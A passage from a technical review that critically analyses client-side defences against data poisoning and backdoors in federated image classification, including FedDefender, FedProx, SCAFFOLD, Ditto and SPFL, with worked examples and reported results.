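To illustrate the correction, suppose a model has one parameter, θ. Its loss on the true labels is θ²/2, which is smallest at 0, and the partly wrong labels move the minimum to 0.2. With θ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the gradient on the partly wrong labels is 0.8, so the trial step moves θ to 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. The true-label gradient there is 0.92, so the client updates the original weight to 1 − 0.1 × 0.92 = 0.908. An ordinary training step on the true labels would have reached 0.900.

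This is a first-order approximation. The exact gradient, which is 0.917 in the example, also accounts for how θ̃ depends on θ, and this requires second derivatives. Li and colleagues found that leaving out the second derivatives made training much faster and worked almost as well.

Because their labels were unreliable, they also needed a different target in step 3. They compared the shifted model's predictions with those of a teacher whose weights were a moving average of the student's. A federated client with correct labels can use its labels as the target.

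### What the synthetic noise can and cannot imitate

Preparing a local model for wrong labels may help even when the client's own labels are right, because the server averages that model with others that malicious clients may have trained on wrong labels. A local model that stays accurate when shifted slightly toward such models should lose less accuracy from the averaging.

The trial step only weakly imitates an attack, though. Similar images usually belong to the same class, so Park and colleagues expect only 5–20% of the new labels to be wrong. If all of them were right, the trial step would be an ordinary training step, and the correction would use the gradient from the point where that step lands. This is the extragradient method from optimisation, which is unrelated to poisoning. Park and colleagues did not test the trial step with true labels, so the effect of the wrong labels themselves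 is unknown.

Relabelling is also limited to the classes a client holds. A client without ship pictures never relabels anything as a ship, so the meta update cannot prepare its model for that kind of error.

Park and colleagues do not specify where to search for the 10 neighbours, so anyone reimplementing the method has to decide. Li and colleagues searched within a batch of 128 images and relabelled only some of them, whereas FedDefender relabels every image and uses batches of 64. A balanced batch of that size from ten classes contains about six images of each, so at least four or five of any image's 10 neighbours belong to another class. That would make nearly half the labels wrong, far more than the intended 5–20%. Skewed client data would reduce the error, but with 100 classes most of the labels would probably still be wrong. To get the intended noise level, a client probably has to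 search its whole dataset, which means computing and storing features for every image.

The published algorithm takes the auxiliary classifier as an input but returns only the local model, which suggests that each client keeps its own auxiliary classifier between rounds. A client that skips several rounds would then attach an old classifier to early layers that have since changed.

### The cost of a defended batch

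The table counts the work for one batch, leaving out the neighbour search.

| | Ordinary training | FedDefender |
|---|---|---|
| Forward passes through the local model | 1 | 3 |
| Forward passes through the teacher | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient computations | 1 | 3 |
| Lasting changes to the weights | 1 | 2 |

A gradient computation takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, so a defended batch takes about 3.3 times as long as an ordinary one. The client also has to hold the teacher in memory.

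The last row matters because FedDefender might improve accuracy simply by training more. With 20 clients, each holds 2,500 CIFAR-10 training images on average, or about 40 batches. An ordinary client therefore updates its weights about 40 times per round, and a defended client about 80 times. Both updates in each defended batch use the true labels. In the one-parameter example, the meta update followed by an ordinary step brings the weight from 1 to 0.817, close to the 0.810 reached by two ordinary steps.

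### Results on CIFAR-10

Park and colleagues trained ResNet18 for 100 rounds with 20 clients, four of them malicious, and the server picked 10 clients per round. They split the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet at δ = 0.5, and divided FEMNIST, a set of handwritten character images in 62 classes, among the clients by writer.

Park and colleagues combined FedDefender with six server rules: plain averaging, the median, the trimmed mean, Multi-Krum, Norm Bound and ResidualBase. Norm Bound drops any update whose length exceeds a threshold, and ResidualBase scores each parameter by its distance from a robust estimate. For Multi-Krum and Norm Bound, they assumed a known maximum number of attackers, which the operator of a real server would have to guess.

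The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, averaged over the last five rounds, first with ordinary clients and then with FedDefender.

| Server rule | Label flipping | LIE | STAT-OPT | DYN-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 68.80 → 78.17 | 73.40 → 79.69 | 73.74 → 79.77 | 62.37 → 68.78 |
| Median | 62.02 → 72.96 | 55.71 → 60.58 | 53.37 → 60.88 | 74.71 → 81.86 |
| Trimmed mean | 75.52 → 81.06 | 39.19 → 42.86 | 64.46 → 82.53 | 72.80 → 81.29 |
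| Norm Bound | 67.36 → 74.05 | 12.30 → 14.00 | 64.15 → 82.45 | 72.54 → 81.47 |
| Multi-Krum | 73.09 → 81.87 | 41.46 → 46.30 | 75.56 → 82.33 | 71.49 → 80.94 |
| ResidualBase | 73.61 → 79.28 | 74.53 → 83.19 | 70.24 → 77.81 | 74.40 → 83.48 |

FedDefender improved accuracy in every case, by 18 points with the trimmed mean and Norm Bound under STAT-OPT and by 4 to 11 points in most other cases.

FedDefender did not fix the server rules that failed under LIE. With Norm Bound, accuracy rose only from 12.30% to 14.00%, when guessing would give 10%. With Multi-Krum, the defended model averaged 79.05% over its best five rounds but ended at 46.30%, almost 33 points lower. The choice of server rule mattered much more here than FedDefender, since plain averaging with ordinary clients ended at 73.40%, 27 points higher than Multi-Krum with FedDefender.

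Park and colleagues also compared FedDefender with another client-side defence, FL-WBC, under label flipping. With plain averaging at the server, FL-WBC lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 68.80% to 68.25%. FL-WBC was designed to stop backdoors, so it is a weak baseline for this attack.

### The headline gain of 17 to 20%

In their introduction, Park and colleagues write that FedDefender raised accuracy under label flipping by 18% on CIFAR-10, 20% on CIFAR-100, and 17% on both Tiny ImageNet and FEMNIST. These are relative improvements. On CIFAR-100 with plain averaging, accuracy rose from 42.97% to 51.76%, which is 8.8 percentage points, or 20% of the starting value.

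The figures also come from different server rules. Three match the results for plain averaging, but the 18% for CIFAR-10 matches only the result for the median, where accuracy rose by 10.9 points from a low start of 62.02%. With plain averaging, the relative gain on CIFAR-10 was 14%.

Averaged over the six server rules, the gains under label flipping were 7.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 5.7 on CIFAR-100, 1.9 on Tiny ImageNet and 2.7 on FEMNIST. The Tiny ImageNet average depends heavily on plain averaging, where accuracy rose from 30.37% to 35.59%. The average over the best five rounds there rose only from 38.98% to 39.68%, so FedDefender mainly helped by keeping the model from getting worse towards the end.

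### Evidence on each component

Park and colleagues compared four versions of the method on CIFAR-10, with Multi-Krum at the server, to find out which parts matter. They plot accuracy by round but give no exact numbers for the reduced versions. The full method did best, and the meta update alone beat both ordinary training and the meta update with conventional distillation.

The comparison does not include FedDefender's distillation without the meta update, so it cannot show how much the distillation would achieve alone. Another FedDefender experiment suggests that it would achieve less than half of the gain. That experiment kept the meta update but replaced the distillation step with FedProx, which penalises moving away from the global model's weights. With Multi-Krum, this version reached 80.83%, a gain of 7.7 points compared with 8.8 for the full method. With plain averaging, it reached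 74.67%, a gain of 5.9 points compared with 9.4. FedProx may have contributed to these gains, but most of the improvement doesn't depend on the refined labels or the auxiliary classifier.

FedDefender's similarity test bears more directly on the distillation step. Defended local models resembled the clean global model more than the corrupted one, while conventional distillation gave the reverse. However, the clean model is clean for only one round, since it starts from the same θₜ, which earlier attacks have already affected. If the local models come from that same round, each is also part of the clean average, so some extra similarity is expected under any training method. The contrast with conventional distillation is therefore more informative than FedDefender's result alone. It suggests that the refined label and the shallow placement together keep out some of the attacker's influence.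 However, the test measures only agreement between models, which can agree on a wrong answer.

Park and colleagues tested the meta update by shifting the global model's weights in two random directions and measuring accuracy. With the meta update, accuracy was higher and changed more smoothly. They conclude that clients find flatter solutions, where small changes to the weights reduce accuracy only slightly. However, an attacker does not choose a random direction. Extra training could also explain the higher accuracy.

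### How much of the gain comes from resisting the attack

Park and colleagues report no run without attackers. A method that improves accuracy by eight points under attack might improve it as much without one, which would make it a better way to train rather than a defence. Khan and colleagues report both cases for HYDRA-FL, and their results show that this can happen. On CIFAR-10 at δ = 0.1, its MOON version beat FedAvg by 2.7 points under attack and by 2.3 points without one.

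Park and colleagues provide some evidence on this question by varying one setting at a time. All runs in the table use CIFAR-10, label flipping and Multi-Krum, with 20 clients, 20% attackers and δ = 0.5 by default.

| Setting | Ordinary clients | FedDefender | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 73.09 | 81.87 | 8.78 |
| 10% attackers | 74.11 | 80.75 | 6.64 |
| 15% attackers | 73.74 | 81.73 | 7.99 |
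| 25% attackers | 72.52 | 77.99 | 5.47 |
| 10 clients | 82.53 | 84.66 | 2.13 |
| 15 clients | 81.26 | 86.11 | 4.85 |
| 25 clients | 65.18 | 81.67 | 16.49 |
| δ = 1.00 | 79.49 | 84.62 | 5.13 |
| δ = 0.75 | 79.65 | 83.70 | 4.05 |
| δ = 0.25 | 66.66 | 71.68 | 5.02 |

FedDefender's gain rises from 6.6 points with 10% attackers to 8.8 with 20%, then falls to 5.5 with 25%. If it worked mainly by resisting attackers, the gain should grow with their number, at least until there were too many to resist. Changing the heterogeneity produces no steady trend either.

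Raising the share of attackers from 10% to 25% lowered the accuracy of ordinary clients by only 1.6 points, so label flipping does little harm when the server uses Multi-Krum. If the same trend continued down to zero attackers, ordinary clients would reach about 75%. FedDefender reached 81–82% with attackers present. A defence that only cancelled the effect of the attack could not beat ordinary training without an attack, so most of this gain probably comes from better or longer training. The 75% estimate extrapolates from single runs and applies only to label flipping with Multi-Krum. The 18-point gains under STAT-OPT may well include real resistance to the attack.

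The results for different numbers of clients also fit the idea that extra training helps. With fewer clients, each holds more data and makes more weight changes per round, and FedDefender's gain shrinks from 16.5 points with 25 clients to 2.1 with 10. An ordinary client in the 10-client run makes about 79 changes per round, nearly the same as a defended client in the 20-client run, and the global models in those two runs reached 82.53% and 81.87%. The comparison is imperfect because clients in the 10-client run also have twice as much data, which makes their updates more reliable.

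Two easy experiments would largely settle the matter. The first would run both kinds of client with no attackers. The second would give ordinary clients either two passes over their data per round, to match the defended clients' number of weight changes, or three, to match their number of gradient computations. The documentation for Park and colleagues' released code lists settings for the share of attackers, the number of local passes, the random seed, and whether training is defended or ordinary. It lists no option for LIE, STAT-OPT or DYN-OPT, so repeating the experiments with those attacks would take more work.

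### The FEMNIST scores

Under label flipping, accuracy on FEMNIST was 12–21% with ordinary clients and 16–22% with FedDefender. Both ranges are far below the roughly 80% that *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reports after 40 rounds of training with only honest clients, in an experiment that appears to use FEMNIST. That experiment divided the data among 300 clients, while Park and colleagues used only 20, each with up to 40,000 images, which should have made their task easier.

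The attacks are unlikely to be the main cause of the low FEMNIST accuracy. Under label flipping, accuracy stayed between 20% and 25% even in each run's best five rounds, whatever the server rule and with or without FedDefender. So little variation suggests a problem in the data preparation, training or evaluation. Park and colleagues do not explain it. Until someone finds the cause, the FEMNIST results are not good evidence for or against the defence.

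### Variation between runs and attempts at replication

Park and colleagues report one result per setting and do not report how much results vary between runs. Each run depends on a random split of the data, a random choice of attackers, and the number of attackers the server happens to pick in the final rounds.

The closest thing to a replication is *FedMID* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024), which shares three authors with *FedDefender*. *FedMID* tested a new server-side defence on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet with the same main settings, including 20 clients, 100 rounds and δ = 0.5. It ran many of the same server rules with ordinary clients but did not include FedDefender, so it checked only FedDefender's baselines.

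Under label flipping on CIFAR-10, their results are mostly similar to those of Park and colleagues. Plain averaging reached 67.82% accuracy in their experiments and 68.80% in Park and colleagues', and Multi-Krum reached 72.75% and 73.09%. The trimmed mean, however, reached 71.43% compared with 75.52%. This four-point difference is nearly as large as the 5.5 points that FedDefender added to the trimmed mean. The agreement on other rules is also weaker evidence than it looks. Both papers report exactly 73.61% for ResidualBase, although one averages the last ten rounds and the other the last five, so the number may come from the same run.

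Han and colleagues also measured how much accuracy varied over the final ten rounds. On CIFAR-10 under label flipping, the standard deviation was about 3.5 points for plain averaging, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum. Averaging five rounds reduces this variation, making it too small to explain most of FedDefender's gains on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, the standard deviations for the median, the trimmed mean, Multi-Krum and ResidualBase ranged from 2.2 to 4.7 points, while FedDefender's gains with those four rules were only 0.2 to 2.1 points. Variation between separate runs could be even larger.

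The results under LIE differ much more. Han and colleagues found 69.91% for the trimmed mean and 66.90% for Multi-Krum, while Park and colleagues found 39.19% and 41.46%. The attack's strength may differ, since Park and colleagues set its intensity to 0.3 and Han and colleagues do not give their value. It is therefore uncertain whether these rules collapse under LIE and whether FedDefender fails to prevent it.

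No independent group appears to have published a rerun of FedDefender between 2024 and 2026. *FedDefender: Backdoor Attack Defense in Federated Learning* (2023) describes an unrelated method with the same name, which finds backdoored client models by comparing their behaviour on synthetic inputs. Its results are not evidence about the meta update or the distillation step.

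## Distillation compared with regularisation for heterogeneous data

FedDefender kept most of its gain when Park and colleagues replaced its distillation step with FedProx, a simpler method from research on heterogeneous data. FedProx, SCAFFOLD and MOON are regularisation methods, which change local training to limit client drift. Like distillation, each keeps the client close to something the server provides, which may be poisoned. The methods differ in what the server provides and in whether a client can compare it with its own labels.

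| Method | What the client stays close to | What a label can check |
|---|---|---|
| FedProx | The global model's weights | Only the global model's overall accuracy |
| SCAFFOLD | The clients' average direction of training | Nothing directly |
| MOON | The global model's features for each local image | Each image, though MOON makes no such check |
| Distillation | The global model's predictions on each local image | Each image |

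### FedProx and the distance between weights

Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, introduced FedProx. Client k starts from the global weights θₜ and minimises

Fₖ(θ) + (μ/2) ‖θ − θₜ‖²

where Fₖ is its ordinary loss on its own data and μ is the penalty. The second term adds μ(θ − θₜ) to the gradient, so the pull towards the global weights is zero at the start and grows as the client moves away.

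Poison enters through θₜ. Suppose a model has one parameter, the client's own data favour θ = 1, and an attack has moved the global weight to −1. If the client's loss is (θ − 1)²/2, which has a curvature of one, the solution satisfies

(θ − 1) + μ(θ + 1) = 0, so θ = (1 − μ)/(1 + μ)

With a penalty of 0.1, the client ends at 0.82, close to the value that best fits its data. With a penalty of 1, it ends at 0, only halfway from the poisoned value to the best fit. Both penalties are realistic. Li and colleagues tried 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 on five datasets without attackers, and the best penalty was 1 on three datasets, 0.01 on another and 0.001 on the last.

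The result also depends on how strongly the data determine a weight. If the curvature is h instead of one, the solution is (h − μ)/(h + μ). With h = 0.01, a penalty of μ = 0.1 leaves the client at −0.82. Training with FedProx therefore corrects the weights that matter to the client's own examples and leaves the others near their global values. Those other weights retain other clients' knowledge if the global model is sound, but they also retain any damage to it.

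These solutions assume that the client trains until its loss stops falling. A client that takes 40 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, starting from −1, reaches only −0.34 with no penalty. It reaches −0.35 with a penalty of 0.1 and −0.45 with a penalty of 1. When local training is short, the poisoned starting point can limit the client's progress far more than the penalty does.

Over many rounds, FedProx can still amplify an attack. The earlier one-parameter example of amplification has the same form as FedProx's objective. In that example, the global model's error settled at 1.67 instead of 1 when the pull was as strong as the curvature. With a pull a tenth as strong, it would settle at 1.08.

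Li and colleagues suggest raising the penalty by 0.1 whenever the loss rises and lowering it by 0.1 after five consecutive rounds in which the loss falls. This works well against drift, but if the loss rises because the global model is poisoned, the higher penalty would keep honest clients' models closer to the poisoned one.

The paper's main result, an average gain of 22 percentage points in accuracy over FedAvg, gives little evidence about the effect of the penalty alone. It comes from simulations in which 90% of the selected clients did not finish their local training, and FedAvg discarded their work while FedProx used it.

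### SCAFFOLD and its control variates

Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, try to correct drift instead of penalising distance. Each client keeps a control variate cₖ, an estimate of its own usual gradient, and the server keeps c, an estimate of the average gradient across clients. A local step is

θ ← θ − η (gₖ(θ) − cₖ + c)

where gₖ is the gradient on the current batch and η is the learning rate. Subtracting cₖ removes what is peculiar to the client, and adding c replaces it with the direction that suits everyone. After m steps, which end at θₖ, the client updates its control variate:

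cₖ⁺ = cₖ − c + (θₜ − θₖ)/(mη)

Substituting the local steps into this formula shows that cₖ⁺ is simply the client's average gradient over the round. The client sends the change in its control variate along with its model update, and the server computes

c ← c + (1/N) Σₖ (cₖ⁺ − cₖ)

where N is the total number of clients and the sum covers those in the round.

SCAFFOLD gives malicious clients a second way to influence honest ones. Every honest client starts from θₜ and also adds c to each of its gradients, and malicious clients help to determine c. They can corrupt c without deliberately tampering with it, because a client that trains on flipped labels but otherwise follows the procedure reports a control variate based on those labels.

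The server also computes c as a weighted sum, so one client can shift it by any amount, as with plain averaging. Using Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean on the model updates does not protect c unless the server also applies a robust rule to the control variates. In the one-parameter example, if the honest correction is zero and an attacker adds 2 to c, the client's solution moves from 1 to −1, even if the global weights are clean. Unlike FedProx's pull, the false correction acts at full strength from the first step.

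Han, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Mind the Cost of Scaffold!* that tampered control variates can make honest clients help maintain a backdoor. After the attacker stopped, the backdoor lasted up to three times as long as those from earlier attacks.

SCAFFOLD's advantage is uncertain. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that it converges no matter how much the clients' data differ. But according to *How Edge of Stability Hinders SCAFFOLD in Federated Optimization* (2026), it performs worse in deep learning than the theory predicts, and practitioners still prefer FedAvg.

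### What a label can check

The main argument for distillation is that a client can compare each of the teacher's predictions with the true label and discount the teacher where it is wrong. FedProx applies a single penalty to the whole model, so a client cannot discount the global model only on the examples it gets wrong.

To see why this matters, suppose a model has one weight for cats and one for birds, and the correct value of each is 1. An attack has moved the global cat weight to −1 but left the bird weight alone. The client has good cat pictures, which favour the correct value of 1. Its few bird pictures are unrepresentative and favour −1. With unit curvature, FedProx gives

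cat weight = (1 − μ)/(1 + μ), bird weight = −(1 − μ)/(1 + μ)

With a penalty of 0.1, the cat weight is 0.82 and the bird weight is −0.82. With a penalty of 1, both are 0. The two weights sum to zero at every penalty, so the client loses as much on birds as it gains on cats. A penalty of 0.1 on the cat weight and 10 on the bird weight would bring both to 0.82, but a client cannot set penalties this way in a real network because the weights do not divide neatly by class.

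FedDefender's cosine rule has a similar effect, because it gives the teacher little weight on the cat pictures and a lot on the bird pictures. The FedSSD paper (He et al.) criticises FedProx and MOON for not adapting to how well the global model performs.

The argument is weaker against MOON than against FedProx. MOON compares features image by image, so a client could run the global model's output layer on the same features, check the prediction against the label and scale MOON's loss accordingly. Park and colleagues compared FedDefender only with ordinary MOON, which does not scale its loss this way.

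A FedProx client can also check the global model's accuracy on labelled images held out of training and lower the penalty if accuracy is poor. This single number is a reasonable guide when an attack damages all classes about equally. It works badly when the damage falls on a few classes, because the client then has to give up the global model's good knowledge of the other classes to avoid the errors in those few.

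Distillation has an advantage over FedProx only for errors that the client's own labelled data can reveal. For other errors, such as those on classes missing from its data, the client cannot check the teacher, just as it could not check the global weights under FedProx.

### FedDefender's direct comparison

Park and colleagues tested the alternatives by keeping FedDefender's meta update, which trains the model to tolerate wrong labels, and replacing only the distillation step. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent. "Final" is the average over the last five rounds, and "best" is the average over the five most accurate rounds.

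| Added to the meta update | Plain average, final | Plain average, best | Multi-Krum, final | Multi-Krum, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedDefender's distillation | 78.17 | 79.96 | 81.87 | 82.78 |
| SCAFFOLD | 74.81 | 78.52 | 80.32 | 80.57 |
| FedProx | 74.67 | 78.01 | 80.83 | 82.01 |
| MOON | 73.13 | 75.12 | 78.05 | 78.99 |

Distillation came first in every column. With plain averaging, its final accuracy was 3.4 points above SCAFFOLD's, 3.5 above FedProx's and 5.0 above MOON's. Its lead over the best rounds was smaller, at 1.4 points for SCAFFOLD and 2.0 for FedProx, which suggests that much of the benefit is stability. Park and colleagues report that accuracy with the other methods swung sharply when the server happened to pick many attackers, while accuracy with distillation stayed steady. This stability is useful when the server cannot choose the best round in advance.

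With Multi-Krum, distillation's lead over FedProx shrinks to 1.0 point at the end of training and 0.8 in the best rounds, which is too small to establish that distillation is better. If accuracy varied independently between rounds with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, as in the *FedMID* experiments, the difference between two five-round averages would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The 3.5-point lead over FedProx with plain averaging would then be suggestive, and only the lead over MOON with plain averaging would exceed two standard deviations.

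The narrower margin makes sense if the label check is responsible for the advantage. When Multi-Krum removes more of the poison, the global model makes fewer errors for the check to catch. But a better server rule leaves any method less room to improve, so the numbers are not enough to confirm this explanation.

Tuning could also account for some of the difference. Park and colleagues do not report the FedProx penalty or the MOON coefficient, or whether they tuned either. In the original FedProx experiments, the best penalty varied by a factor of 1,000 across datasets, so one badly chosen value could easily lower its score by a point. They also do not explain how the server combined SCAFFOLD's control variates. If the server averaged them, label-flipping clients could influence every honest client through the server's control variate, c, even when Multi-Krum rejected their model updates.

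The comparison covers one dataset, one level of heterogeneity (δ = 0.5) and label flipping with 20% attackers. It does not include STAT-OPT, under which FedDefender had some of its largest gains. It also gives no exact score for the meta update alone, so it is unclear whether FedProx improved the meta update's results or merely did not worsen them.

Other studies provide even less evidence. Khan and colleagues tested only FedNTD and MOON, and all 17 defences in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues work at the server. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare FedProx, SCAFFOLD, MOON and distillation under the same poisoning attack.

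*A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning* (2025) compares federated learning methods without attackers. In one group of its CIFAR-10 tests, accuracy at the highest level of heterogeneity was 65.8% with FedAvg, 65.9% with FedProx and 63.5% with MOON. Across the whole study, MOON ranked first 16 times, FedProx 7 times and FedAvg 4 times, though MOON needed more rounds to converge. FedProx often behaves almost exactly like FedAvg, so its strong results when combined with the meta update may come mostly from the meta update.

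### Ditto: a personal model with an adjustable pull

Regularisation has its best evidence against poisoning in a different arrangement, where each client keeps a model for its own use. In Ditto, which Li, Hu and colleagues (2020) introduced, a client trains two models in each round:

1. It trains a copy of the global model in the ordinary way and sends the server the update.
2. It trains a personal model v, which it never sends, with the step v ← v − η(∇Fₖ(v) + μ(v − θₜ)).

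Ditto's second step has the same penalty as FedProx, but the personal model carries over from round to round instead of restarting from the poisoned weights. In the one-parameter example, the client can therefore gradually reach 0.82 rather than stopping at −0.35 after 40 steps. The personal models can carry over because the server never averages them, so they don't need a common starting point. With a penalty of zero, Ditto reduces to each client training alone, whereas FedProx reduces to FedAvg.

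Li and colleagues derive the best penalty for a simple problem in which each client estimates a single number:

μ* = (σ²/n) · N / (N · s² + (f/(N − 1)) · (a² − s²))

Each of the N clients has n noisy observations with variance σ². The honest clients' true values have variance s², and the f malicious clients' values have a larger variance a². With 20 clients, σ² = 1, n = 10 and s² = 0.1, the best penalty is 1 without attackers. It falls to 0.49 if four clients are malicious and a² = 10. It also falls when clients have more data or differ more from one another. The derivation assumes that malicious values scatter around the same centre as honest ones, so it does not cover attackers who all shift their values in the same direction.

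For FedProx, the theory implies the opposite about heterogeneity, since Li, Sahu and colleagues need a larger penalty to guarantee progress when clients differ more. The conflict arises because FedProx trains a shared model, which needs the clients to stay close to one another, while a personal model only has to suit one client. A FedProx user who expects both heterogeneous data and an attack therefore has reason to raise the penalty because of the heterogeneity and to lower it because of the attack.

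The table shows mean accuracy, in per cent, on honest clients' own test data. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing. In label poisoning, the attackers use wrong labels, and in model replacement, they scale up their updates to dominate the average. The server used plain averaging throughout.

| Data and attack | Shared model | Training alone | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, no attack | 91.1 | 87.6 | 94.3 |
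| Fashion-MNIST, label poisoning, 20% malicious | 89.7 | 87.4 | 94.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, label poisoning, 80% malicious | 75.3 | 87.9 | 90.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, model replacement, 50% malicious | 27.5 | 87.6 | 87.3 |
| FEMNIST, no attack | 80.4 | 62.8 | 83.4 |
| FEMNIST, label poisoning, 20% malicious | 77.3 | 62.0 | 80.2 |
| FEMNIST, label poisoning, 80% malicious | 57.4 | 60.7 | 67.2 |
| FEMNIST, model replacement, 20% malicious | 31.4 | 62.0 | 61.3 |

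Unlike Park and colleagues, Li and colleagues report results without attackers, so readers can separate resistance to the attack from the ordinary benefit of a personal model. On FEMNIST, Ditto's lead over the shared model was 3.0 points without an attack and 2.9 with 20% label poisoning, which gives no sign of extra resistance. The lead grew to 9.8 points at 80% poisoning and was far larger under model replacement. In the worst cases, Ditto did about as well as a client training alone, which is a useful minimum when the shared model has collapsed.

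The experiments also make Ditto's penalty easier to choose by assuming that clients know whether an attack is strong. Each client with enough validation data picks its penalty from 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 under a strong attack, or from 0.1, 1 and 2 otherwise. A real client would have to infer the attack's strength from how badly the global model performs on its data.

Li and colleagues also tried replacing Ditto's weight penalty with a symmetrised KL divergence, which matches the global model's predictions without checking them against labels. With half the clients poisoning labels, the KL version scored 75.2% on FEMNIST, compared with 76.7% for Ditto, and 70.8% on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, compared with 72.1%. The comparison is imperfect because the KL version fine-tuned a finished global model while Ditto trained both models together, but it gives no reason to think that matching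 predictions is safer in itself. If distillation has an advantage in FedDefender, it probably comes from the label check and from keeping the teacher's loss out of the later layers.

Ditto does not repair the shared model, because clients send the same updates as in FedAvg. Its scores are also not comparable with FedDefender's, because Ditto's clients are tested on data like their own. A client with no ship pictures therefore keeps its score even if its model forgets how to recognise ships.

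### Choosing a method

The choice between distillation and regularisation depends first on whether the system must produce one shared model. If each client needs a model only for its own kind of data, Ditto is the better-supported choice, especially when there may be many attackers or the server has no robust aggregation rule. It also works well with server defences. On FEMNIST, when 10% of clients carried out a model replacement attack, limiting the size of updates raised Ditto's accuracy from 69.5% to 81.3%.

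FedDefender's distillation has the best results for a shared model under untargeted poisoning, and its advantage is clearest when the server averages updates without filtering them. If the server uses a rule that works well against the expected attack, the meta update with a small FedProx penalty may do about as well and is easier to build. SCAFFOLD is a poor choice unless the server also protects the control variates. None of these methods defends against backdoors.

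Greater heterogeneity makes the choice harder because clients that lack many classes gain the most from the global model's knowledge but are least able to check it. If attacks are unlikely, FedNTD or MOON may be worth using for their accuracy. If attacks are likely, FedNTD is risky on very heterogeneous data, where it performed well below FedAvg. A weak pull towards the global model is then safer than a strong one, whether it acts on predictions or on weights.

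On phones and other small devices, the choice may depend on computing power. If a gradient computation counts as two forward passes, FedProx and SCAFFOLD need about as much computation per batch as ordinary training, though SCAFFOLD doubles the communication. Ordinary distillation needs a third more computation than ordinary training, MOON two thirds more, and Ditto twice as much if it trains both models equally long. FedDefender needs 3.3 times as much, and replacing its distillation with FedProx only reduces this to about 3 times, because most of the computation is in the meta update. A client that lacks the computing power for this should consider FedProx alone with a penalty of 0.01 or less, and expect accuracy close to FedAvg's.

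## Removing backdoors with a teacher the client trusts

FedDefender's label check cannot detect a backdoor, because an honest client's pictures contain no triggers and the poisoned model classifies them correctly. To remove a backdoor, the client can reverse the roles, using a model it has reason to trust as the teacher and the global model it has received as the student. The client still starts from the global weights, so its update should average well with the others, but distillation cleans those weights before it sends them back.

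Training on correct labels alone often fails to remove a backdoor. Clean pictures barely activate the parts of the network that respond to a trigger, so training on them does little to change those parts. *BDPFL* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a fine-tuning-based defence against four backdoors. Attack success fell from 71–86% to 19–55%, which still leaves a usable backdoor.

It is hard for the client to find a suitable teacher. A model trained only on the client's own data has no backdoor, but that data contains few examples and may not cover every class. Learning from the global model as well lets the teacher recognise more, but may also give it the backdoor.

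### Attention maps

Several of these defences compare teacher and student inside the network as well as at the output. A convolutional layer produces a stack of grids, or channels, each of which records where some pattern appears in the picture. An attention map combines the channels into a single grid that shows where the layer responds most strongly. Ma, Qi and colleagues, in *Fed-NAD*, give this as one way to compute it:

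A(φ) = Σᵢ |φᵢ|ᵖ

Here φᵢ is channel i and p is a power greater than 1. The loss for a layer is the distance between the student's map and the teacher's, after dividing each map by its length:

ℓ = ‖ A(φ)/‖A(φ)‖ − A(φ̂)/‖A(φ̂)‖ ‖

where φ comes from the student and φ̂ from the teacher.

Suppose a layer divides a picture of a cat into four regions. The teacher's map is (3, 4, 0, 0), so the teacher responds only to the two regions that contain the cat. The student's map is (3, 4, 0, 2), with an extra response in the corner where the attacker places triggers. The loss is 0.38, and training lowers it by weakening the response in the corner.

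The client computes both maps on clean pictures, so it never sees the response to a trigger. The method works only if the backdoor also changes the maps slightly when no trigger is present. Such a change is more likely to show up in the maps than in the outputs, because an 8 × 8 map gives the student 64 numbers to match, while the output for ten classes gives only ten. An attacker who trains a malicious model to produce normal maps on clean pictures could avoid much of the correction.

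### SPFL: learning from last round's local model

SPFL, short for self-purified federated learning, uses the client's own local model from the previous round as the teacher. In each round, an honest client does the following:

1. It receives the global model, which becomes the student, and loads its saved local model as the teacher.
2. It trains the student on the true labels while matching the teacher's outputs and attention maps.
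3. It trains the teacher as well, so the teacher also learns from the student.
4. It sends the student's update to the server and keeps the cleaned local model for the next round.

The student's loss has the form

L = CE(y, p) + λₜ · D_out + νₜ · D_att

where D_out measures the difference between the two models' outputs and D_att the difference between their attention maps. The weights λₜ and νₜ grow linearly with the round number t.

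The experiments used ten clients, up to nine of them malicious. Attack success stayed near 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. With ten classes, a model without a backdoor would score about the same if the test included triggered pictures that already belonged to the attacker's chosen class.

The attention maps were essential to this result. When SPFL distilled only the outputs, attack success rose to 1 on MNIST and 0.97 on CIFAR-10. This would be expected if both models already classify the client's clean pictures correctly, because their outputs would then be nearly the same and the output loss would be too small to change the student much.

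The low attack success with nine malicious clients was almost certainly measured on the honest client's model after cleaning. If the server averages ten equally weighted updates, the honest client contributes only a tenth of the change, which is too little to keep a backdoor out of the global model. A client using such a defence should therefore make predictions with its cleaned local model rather than the global model it receives at the end of training.

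A client that trains alone also has no backdoor, however many other clients are malicious, so SPFL is worth using only if its cleaned model is more accurate than one the client trains alone. It can be more accurate even with nine attackers, because they need the global model to perform well on clean pictures and so may contribute useful knowledge along with the backdoor.

### How a backdoor can reach the teacher

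SPFL's teacher is last round's local model, which started from last round's global model, so the teacher already contains any part of the backdoor that survived cleaning. It can also pick up the backdoor by learning from the current student.

A simple calculation shows how this can build up. Let a number between 0 and 1 stand for the strength of the backdoor, and suppose that every global model arrives with a strength of 1. Distillation removes 95% of the difference between student and teacher, and the cleaned student becomes the next teacher. If the teacher's strength is b, the next teacher's is

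b′ = b + 0.05 · (1 − b)

If the first teacher is clean, the backdoor's strength is 0.05 after one round, 0.40 after ten and 0.92 after fifty. Distillation alone only delays the backdoor, because each teacher is slightly worse than the one before.

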